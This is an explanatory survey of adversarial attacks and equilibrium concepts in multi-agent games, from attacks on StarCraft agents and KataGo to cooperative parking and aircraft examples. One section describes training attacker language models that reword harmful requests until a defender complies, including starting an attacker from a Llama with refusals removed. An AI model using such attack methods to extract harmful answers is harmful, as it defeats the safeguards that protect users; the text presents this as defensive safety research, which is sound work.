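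In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues developed a stronger attack for games that aren't exactly zero-sum. In these games, an attacker can raise its own reward without hurting the victim, so their attacker maximises the difference between its reward and the victim's. This raised the attacker's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 31% to 98%.

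Retraining against the stronger attacker gave better protection. In StarCraft II, an agent retrained this way avoided defeat in 89% of games against that attacker, compared with 4% for an agent retrained against the earlier kind. In You Shall Not Pass, the figures were 93% and 86%. Mixing in normal games prevented the forgetting, and the runner's win rate against a regular blocker fell only from 60% to 59%. The attackers in these games were trained before the agents were retrained, so the results don't show how the agents would do against attackers trained afterward.

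The stronger attacker also found a loophole in the ants' version of sumo. The rules counted a game as a draw if a player fell out of the ring without touching its opponent, so the attacker learned to jump out and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blindfolding the victim made no difference, and retraining could not have fixed the rule.

### Training toward an equilibrium

Repeating the retraining many times may not produce a robust agent. In the two-spot game, a parker that learns the best reply to each new blocker would switch between the near and far spots forever. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the same cycling in a coin-matching game. In its experiments, repeated retraining failed to converge in any of the four games tested, including You Shall Not Pass.

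Their own method, PATROL, keeps a small pool of policies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. For each policy, find the opponent in the other side's pool that does best against it.
2. Train the policy against that opponent for a while.
3. Update a neural network that estimates the expected payoff.

After the last round, the method picks the strongest policy on each side. Training against the strongest available opponent narrows the gap between the payoff a side can guarantee itself and the payoff its opponent can hold it to, a gap that is zero at an equilibrium.

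Guo and colleagues prove that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium under conditions on the learning rate and the payoff function. The proof also assumes that each side's pool of policies is large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent for every policy on the other side. Their main experiments use only two policies per side, so the theorem is better evidence for the method's design than for how well any particular trained robot plays.

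Guo and colleagues trained fresh attackers against PATROL's agents in six games, using both the original attack and a stronger one. On average, no attacker did better than the opponent that had trained alongside the agent, whereas fresh attackers did do better against ordinary self-play agents. Training for You Shall Not Pass took 41.5 hours with PATROL, compared with 24 hours for self-play.

A newly trained attacker can still win most of its games against an equilibrium strategy, because such a strategy guarantees only the value of the game, which may favour the attacker. When PATROL's two agents for You Shall Not Pass play each other, one wins 76% of the time, so the other can be perfectly robust and still lose about three-quarters of its games.

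The measured improvement was also modest in one test of that game. Guo and colleagues used their 2021 attack and added intermediate rewards, which meant the game was no longer exactly zero-sum. The attack won 71% of games against PATROL's weaker side, compared with 77% against the self-play agent in the same role. Against PATROL's stronger side, it won 23%, compared with 29% against the self-play agent in that role.

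### Attacks on Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an attack that reliably defeats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attack works even though Go should be an easier game to defend. Go is exactly zero-sum, both players see the whole board, an attacker can only place stones on it, and the best programs play far better than any human.

The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups until it can no longer save them. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer.

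Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to start a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions containing such rings, which the program's developer had already tried. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

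The first two defences worked against known attacks. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and after each of the nine rounds it could beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time when it searched enough. Fresh attackers still won:

| Defence | Fresh attacker | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
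| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Uses a new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker with a long ring | 512 | 81% |

KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with a search of 64, so the attacks beat a strong program, not a deliberately weakened one. The attacker in the first row used only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, and the one in the last row used less than 5%. Searching more made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

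The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the old network type can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. An agent that trains only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are all easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each version it practised against without learning the general rule, so the next attacker only had to change the shape. KataGo therefore learned much less from nine rounds of attack and defence than one would expect from so many practice games.

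PATROL does not settle whether training toward an equilibrium would fix this. Guo and colleagues expect they could adapt the method to turn-based games such as Go, but their guarantee doesn't apply to those games.

### Adversarial training as a zero-sum game

The defences so far mostly repair an agent that has already been trained. *Adversarial training* can instead include an attacker from the start. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second learner controls disturbances to the first learner's surroundings. According to Gleave and colleagues, the adversary in this line of work may push on a robot's body or change the friction of the floor.

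The robot, or *protagonist*, tries to maximise its expected payoff *V*, and the adversary tries to minimise it:

max over the protagonist's policy of min over the adversary's policy of *V*.

A parking car could train this way against an adversary that controlled the grip of its tyres. The designers would have to limit that control, since a car with no grip can't learn anything. The limit also determines what the training can protect against, so a car that has practised only on wet roads may still fail on ice.

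Only the protagonist is deployed, and the adversary is used just to train it. The programs described earlier that learned safety filters against simulated disturbances used the same idea.

The formula lets the adversary reply to the protagonist's policy. By the minimax theorem, the order in which the two sides choose their probabilities doesn't matter in a matrix game. Guo and colleagues warn that the order can matter for neural networks, so solving the problem in one order may not lead to an equilibrium. They conclude that this kind of training gives no guarantee.

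A protagonist that solved the max-min problem would have the best possible worst-case result, whether or not its policy was part of an equilibrium. In practice, training only improves both policies step by step. The adversary may settle on a weak attack, and the protagonist then learns to resist that attack instead of the worst one.

### Attacker and defender language models

Developers have recently applied the same approach to language models. They train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword the requests until a model complies. Developers commonly respond by training an attacker model, retraining the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeating, much as in the nine rounds of Go.

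Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. Their method, AdvGame, starts from a request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewords it in two ways, and the defender writes two answers to each version. A third model, the judge, picks the better answer to each version for the defender, then compares the two picks to decide which rewording worked better for the attacker. The attacker and defender both learn from these choices.

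The judge compares answers in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one reliably. It also checks that a reworded request keeps its original meaning. Otherwise the attacker could win by replacing a harmful request with a harmless one.

An earlier method from 2025, Self-RedTeam, treats the contest as zero-sum and uses one model in both roles. Paulus and colleagues object to both choices. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender answers badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. This is too easy, and it teaches the defender little about harmful requests. AdvGame rewards the attacker only for making the defender treat one kind of request as the other:

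| Request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steer to safe, related information | Get a compliant answer |
| Harmless | Give a helpful answer | Get the defender to steer away |

Gibberish achieves neither side's goal. The second row also keeps the defender from becoming safe by refusing everything, because the attacker gets a reward for provoking a needless refusal.

They object to using one model for both roles because a defender that can write effective attacks when asked is already unsafe. Training for one role can also interfere with the other. For example, the attacker may learn to refuse to attack. Refusal was a problem even with separate models. The safety-trained version of Llama, one of the two model families they used, refused to write attacks, so they had to start the Llama attacker from a version with the refusals removed.

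The defender has an advantage over the parker because it reads the prompt before it answers, while the parker has to move without seeing the blocker's move. If the defender could learn the best answer to every prompt separately, its strategy wouldn't depend on how the attacker chose prompts. Paulus and colleagues use this to show that an idealised version of their game has a single equilibrium. A real model can't train on every prompt, so the attacker matters because it decides which ones the defender trains on.

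Paulus and colleagues report that the resulting defender achieved the best results to date on HarmBench, a standard test with harmful requests. It also resisted attacks adapted to it better than earlier defended models did, and was at least as useful as the original model on ordinary tasks. The safety results only compare it with other defences, so they don't establish a limit on how well a new attacker could do. Developers can also use the trained attacker to test other models.

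### Attacks on teams trained to be safe

Training an agent to avoid harm doesn't remove the problem either. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies cooperating agents that have learned to do a task while keeping their expected harm below a limit. The attacker slightly alters what only a few randomly chosen agents observe, and it can't join the game as another player. A comparable attack on a fleet of parking cars would shift some cars' position readings by a few centimetres.

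The other agents may notice that something is wrong and compensate, for example by braking, so the attack, called MinMax, works in two stages. It first looks for the actions by the affected agents that would do the most harm even if the others responded as well as they could, within limits. It then searches for small changes to the affected agents' observations that make their policies choose those actions.

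Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added harm that is proportional to the size of the changes and to the square of the number of affected agents. This makes it plausible that an attacker gains more by reaching more agents, but doesn't prove it, because the actual harm may be far below the bound.

In tests on several tasks and training methods, MinMax caused substantially more harm than earlier attacks while the team's task reward stayed about the same. An operator who monitored only how many cars parked might not notice the attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the safety training itself may contribute to the weakness, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the state of the whole system and the algorithms the agents use, so it is a demanding test of a design but a poor estimate of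 how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

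## What changes if the other car is not an enemy?

Two drivers who want the same parking space disagree about who should get it, but neither wants a crash, which would be worse for both of them than losing the space. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes the same point about two self-driving cars on one road, which would lose far more from a collision than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

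In the parking game, damage to the blocker's own car doesn't count against it. If the blocker had to pay for repairs, a crash would hurt both sides and the game would no longer be zero-sum. It would be a *general-sum game*, in which each player has its own payoff and one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

### Two drivers and one space

Suppose two cars reach an empty space at the same moment, with another space farther away. Each driver can take the near space or give way. Each entry lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

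| | Second driver takes it | Second driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First driver takes it | −11, −11 | 4, 1 |
| First driver gives way | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver takes the space and the other gives way. In the third, each driver takes it with probability 1/4. Against a driver who does this, taking the space is worth 4 × 3/4 − 11 × 1/4 = 0.25 and giving way is worth 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, so neither driver has a reason to change. In this equilibrium, they crash one time in 16.

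*Social welfare*, the sum of the players' payoffs, is 5 when one driver gives way and 0.5 when both choose at random.

The drivers can share the good outcomes fairly if they both see the same coin toss. The first driver takes the space on heads and the second takes it on tails, so they never crash and each averages 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the arrangement, because the driver who loses the toss knows that the other is about to drive in.

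This is a *correlated equilibrium*. A random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying its own recommendation. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the signal recommends *a* to the first driver and *b* to the second, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first driver's payoff. For every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′, the signal must satisfy

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × (*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)) ≥ 0, summing over *b*,

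and the second driver has a matching condition. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a driver's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's.

### What the drivers lose

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game's value against any opponent. Here a driver's payoff is 4, 1 or 0.25 depending on the equilibrium, and none of the three equilibrium strategies guarantees its payoff. Suppose the first driver takes the space a quarter of the time, as in the random equilibrium, and the second starts taking it every time. The first driver's average falls from 0.25 to −2, while the second still averages 0.25 and so loses nothing by switching.

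The equilibria are no longer interchangeable either. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both take the space and crash.

Hammond and colleagues tested a clash of this kind with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to move left, which the report gives as the Indian convention. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the mismatch on purpose, so the result shows how much harm a mismatch can do but is little evidence of how often one would occur.

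Having several equilibria can also prevent programs that learn by playing from converging. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* tested an algorithm related to Littman's minimax-Q on two grid games. Learning always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

Nash equilibria are also harder to calculate in general-sum games. Linear programming solves a zero-sum matrix game quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum one. Correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty because their conditions are linear in the probabilities. In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) timed the calculation of both on randomly generated games. In a game with three players and four actions each,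 finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest social welfare took about ten minutes, while finding the best correlated equilibrium by the same measure took 0.08 seconds.

### Three cars at an intersection

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give an example in which three cars meet at an intersection. The second car's path crosses the paths of the other two, which don't cross each other. A car that gets through safely scores 5, and a car that yields scores −5, or −10 if all three yield. In a crash, the car with the right of way loses 100 and the car that should have yielded loses 1,000.

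Social welfare is highest when the second car yields and the other two go, which gives the drivers payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. Because this leaves the second driver worse off than the others, the paper also looks for the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the drivers' payoffs. Without a signal, the fairest Nash equilibrium has all three cars yielding most of the time, with average payoffs between −9.9 and −9.3. With a signal, the second car can go half the time and the other two can go the other half, so each driver's average payoff is 0.

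The paper then makes the second driver reckless by setting its payoff from a three-way crash at −4.5. Its payoff from yielding is −5, so it will no longer yield if it is sure that both others are going. In the best Nash equilibrium, the other two now yield to it, so caring less about a crash raises its payoff from −5 to 5.

A signal takes away nearly all of that advantage. In the best correlated equilibrium, the second car still yields and the others go. The signal only has to hold the first car back now and then without telling the second driver. If the second driver disobeys on one of those occasions, it hits only the third car and loses 1,000. With these payoffs, about one occasion in 2,000 is enough. (The first driver needs a reason to obey as well, so on still rarer occasions the signal has to let the second car go.)

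### A second parking model

In their 2022 paper on equilibria, Yan and colleagues study two cars and two parking spots on a five-by-four grid, with some cells closed and some one-way. The first car covers two cells per step and the second covers one. Each car loses 1 per step until it is in a spot, and both lose 20 whenever they share a cell. In another version, the second car also earns a bonus of 5.5 if its first move takes it to a particular cell. There is no discounting, and play ends after six or eight steps. Both cars know exactly which cells they are in, so this model doesn't test neural perception.

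The paper looks for equilibria with high social welfare that remain equilibria from every position the cars could reach. It compares two algorithms:

- *Backward induction* starts at the last step and works back, choosing in each position the equilibrium with the highest total from there on.
- *Frozen subgame improvement* starts from any equilibrium, picks one possible course of play, and looks for a better equilibrium along it while holding the strategies elsewhere fixed. Repeating this never lowers the total, but it may stop short of the best one.

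The table gives the sum of the two cars' rewards. The paper doesn't state the number of steps for the Nash results, but eight seems to be intended.

| Rewards | Equilibrium | Steps | Backward induction | Frozen subgame improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | Nash | 8 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Time and bonus | Nash | 8 | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Time and bonus | Correlated | 8 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Time and bonus | Correlated | 6 | −2.5 | Higher than −2.5 |

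The sums imply that collecting the bonus delays the two cars by a combined five steps in the Nash equilibrium, which offsets nearly all of the 5.5. In the correlated equilibrium, it delays them by only two.

In the six-step game, backward induction leaves one car without a spot. It sends the first car to the nearest spot and the second car to collect the bonus, and the second car then runs out of time to reach the other spot. Frozen subgame improvement gets both cars parked, presumably by having the faster car leave the nearer spot to the slower car.

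Backward induction can go wrong because the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at a later position may keep the players from ever going there. In the paper's abstract example, a later position has two equilibria, one that pays the players 0 and 8 and another that pays them 5 and 2. Backward induction picks the first because its total is higher, 8 rather than 7. The first player, expecting 0, then avoids that position and takes a payoff of 1 elsewhere, which may leave the second player with an arbitrarily large loss. If the players had expected 5 and 2, they would have gone there and received 7 in total. This problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria from a given position have the same value.

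Yan and colleagues don't solve this car park problem with a hostile second car, so their results don't show how much worse the first car would do there if it assumed the second was hostile.

### Two aircraft

Their other case study, the aircraft example, does make that comparison. Two aircraft approach each other, and they have a near collision if they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Every second, neural networks give each pilot an advisory, such as not to climb, and the pilot chooses an acceleration. In the cooperative version, both pilots' reward is the height difference at a chosen moment. In the zero-sum version, the second pilot's reward is the negative of the first's.

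The aircraft reach a safe separation sooner in the cooperative version. This is expected because pilots with identical rewards are effectively a team, while the hostile pilot steers toward the other aircraft.

Cooperation doesn't always keep the pilots safe. In another version, they also care about saving fuel and about their trust in the advisories, and they start 50 feet apart in height. If they have two seconds before they lose their horizontal separation, they end up only 82 feet apart. With three seconds they reach 123 feet, and with four they reach 199. Four seconds also gives them enough room to ignore 20–25% of the advisories.

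### What trained cars learn

Programs can also learn to share space by training together, as the cars in Wei and colleagues' CoPark did. Each car has its own reward, which makes parking a general-sum game. Each also gets a precomputed route into its slot. When another car comes close, the learned policy can depart freely from the route's planned speed but must stay closer to its planned steering.

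On scenes from Dragon Lake Parking, adding the routes to ordinary self-play raised the success rate from 51% to 69%, but also raised the collision rate from 3.8% to 13.3% because the routes did not account for moving cars. Letting the policy depart from the routes reduced the collision rate to 3.9% and raised success to 78%. A final stage that corrects small parking errors raised success to 85%.

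The cars learned to queue, to pause halfway into a slot, and to back out so that another car could leave. No reward was specifically for yielding. How well they did depended on the other cars:

| Other cars in the lot | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down for the tested car | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Follow recorded paths and ignore it | 79.7% | 6.0% |
| Use the same learned policy | 80.4% | 3.6% |

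Cars running copies of the same policy avoid collisions by yielding to each other, but they succeed less often because they compete for room in the aisles. Cars that ignore the tested car are a fair stand-in for distracted drivers. None of the cars tried to cause a crash, and all the tests were in simulation.

The balance between parking and safety can be adjusted after training. Moving from the most aggressive setting to the most cautious lowered the policy's collision rate from 8.7% to 2.0% and its parking success rate from 89% to 75%.

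In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found a less even division of labour. They trained two agents with separate neural networks to cross a square grid, either head-on or at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for a collision.

The starting positions were symmetrical, but one agent learned to drive straight across while the other learned to wait or step aside. The agent that drove straight had happened to find the reward first. Once it had settled on the direct route, the other agent's best response was to stay out of its way. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to *hawk–dove*, a model of conflict between animals in which aggression works against a timid opponent but is disastrous against another aggressor.

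The agent that gives way is doing the best it can in its position, and its partner has no reason to start taking turns. Two straight-driving agents from different training runs would presumably crash if they met, though the study didn't test this. CoPark's cars all use the same network, so which car yields has to depend on the situation.

### The argument against assuming an enemy

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI research has concentrated too much on pure conflict. In one of its examples, a driver waiting for someone to pull out of a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would happily let them pass, but one of them might take the space. If the other drivers could credibly promise not to take it, everyone would be better off. A zero-sum game can't represent this problem, because no agreement in such a game can benefit both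 sides.

They also argue that pure conflict is rare. With three or more players, two can usually gain by cooperating against another. There are 144 games with two players and two actions each if only the ranking of outcomes matters, and even among these, the vast majority contain some common interest. That count is weak evidence about the real world because some of these games are much more common than others. At least for cars, a better argument is that a crash harms both drivers.

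Dafoe and colleagues accept that zero-sum games have been productive, because they are easier to solve and their solutions come with worst-case guarantees. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that these games have a clear winner and make progress easy to measure. These are good reasons to start with zero-sum games, but they don't make such games realistic models of traffic.

Treating the other driver as an enemy can also make a car more dangerous to people who mean well. The parker randomises so that the blocker can't predict it, but a driver who is trying to avoid the parker needs to predict it. If two cars meet in a narrow lane and one picks a side at random, they crash half the time, however careful the other driver is.

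### The argument for assuming one

Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that other people will exploit a car that relies on their goodwill. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes an attack on a driverless taxi carrying a passenger in San Francisco. A man blocked and hit the car, which drove off only when he got distracted and stepped far enough away. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an incident report with an AI-generated summary, blames the car's cautious programming and the lack of a remote override.

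Less violent people could take advantage too. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians will step out in front of cars that always yield and that cyclists will stop checking before they merge. It gives no data on how many people do so now. Waymo's cars, however, have become less timid. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that two of them changed lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel, after years in which Waymo's cars were the most polite on the road.

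The San Francisco attack doesn't clearly favour worst-case analysis, though. A worst-case method protects only against the harms its designers include, so a car that planned for the man's worst possible next move, and put avoiding a collision first, would also have stayed where it was. To leave, it would have needed to balance the danger to its passenger against the risk of hitting someone, and SFist asks whether it should have done so.

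The defenders get better support from a simple test in which an agent chooses between two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50, while an opponent that adapts to the agent's habits decides which is which. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that an agent that explicitly modelled the opponent did better than ordinary Q-learning.

### Which assumption is safer?

In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) lets a learning program treat another agent as either a friend or a foe. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the program has to give every other agent one of these labels. It assumes that friends act to maximise its payoff and that foes act to minimise it.

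In the game with one near space, a driver that labels the other a friend expects it to give way, so it takes the space. If both drivers do this, they crash. A driver that labels the other a foe takes the space only one time in 16, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.25 whatever the other does. Two such drivers crash once in 256 meetings, but they average only a tenth of what they would get by tossing a coin for the space. Treating the other driver as a friend is dangerous here because that driver wants the space as well as wanting to avoid a crash.

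Whether a driver should obey a signal depends on how many others ignore it and how bad a crash is. Suppose the signal tells the first driver to take the space, and a fraction *h* of other drivers would take it regardless. The expected payoff is 4(1 − *h*) − 11*h* for taking the space and *h* for giving way, so the first driver should obey only if *h* is below 1/4. If the payoff from a crash were −1,100 instead of −11, *h* would have to be below about 0.4%.

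The worst-case assumption is therefore safer when a crash would be severe, when the other driver has unknown aims or can study the car's habits, and when the car loses little by waiting and harms no one. Assuming shared interests is safer when standing still is dangerous, or when both sides must act to avoid a crash, as with the two aircraft. But that assumption requires some reason to expect the other side to do its part, such as a traffic light, a common convention or the same collision-avoidance system.

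A car that could tell the two cases apart wouldn't have to commit to either assumption. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) calls this a desirable but poorly understood skill for safe agents. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) built a learning program that balances optimism against caution. They prove that it is secure in every general-sum matrix game, meaning roughly that in the long run an opponent can't push its average payoff below what it could have guaranteed by assuming the worst. It also learned to cooperate with copies of itself in many of these games. But it learns about an opponent by playing it repeatedly, and it can recover from losing some early rounds, whereas a driver usually meets a stranger only once and may crash if that encounter goes badly.
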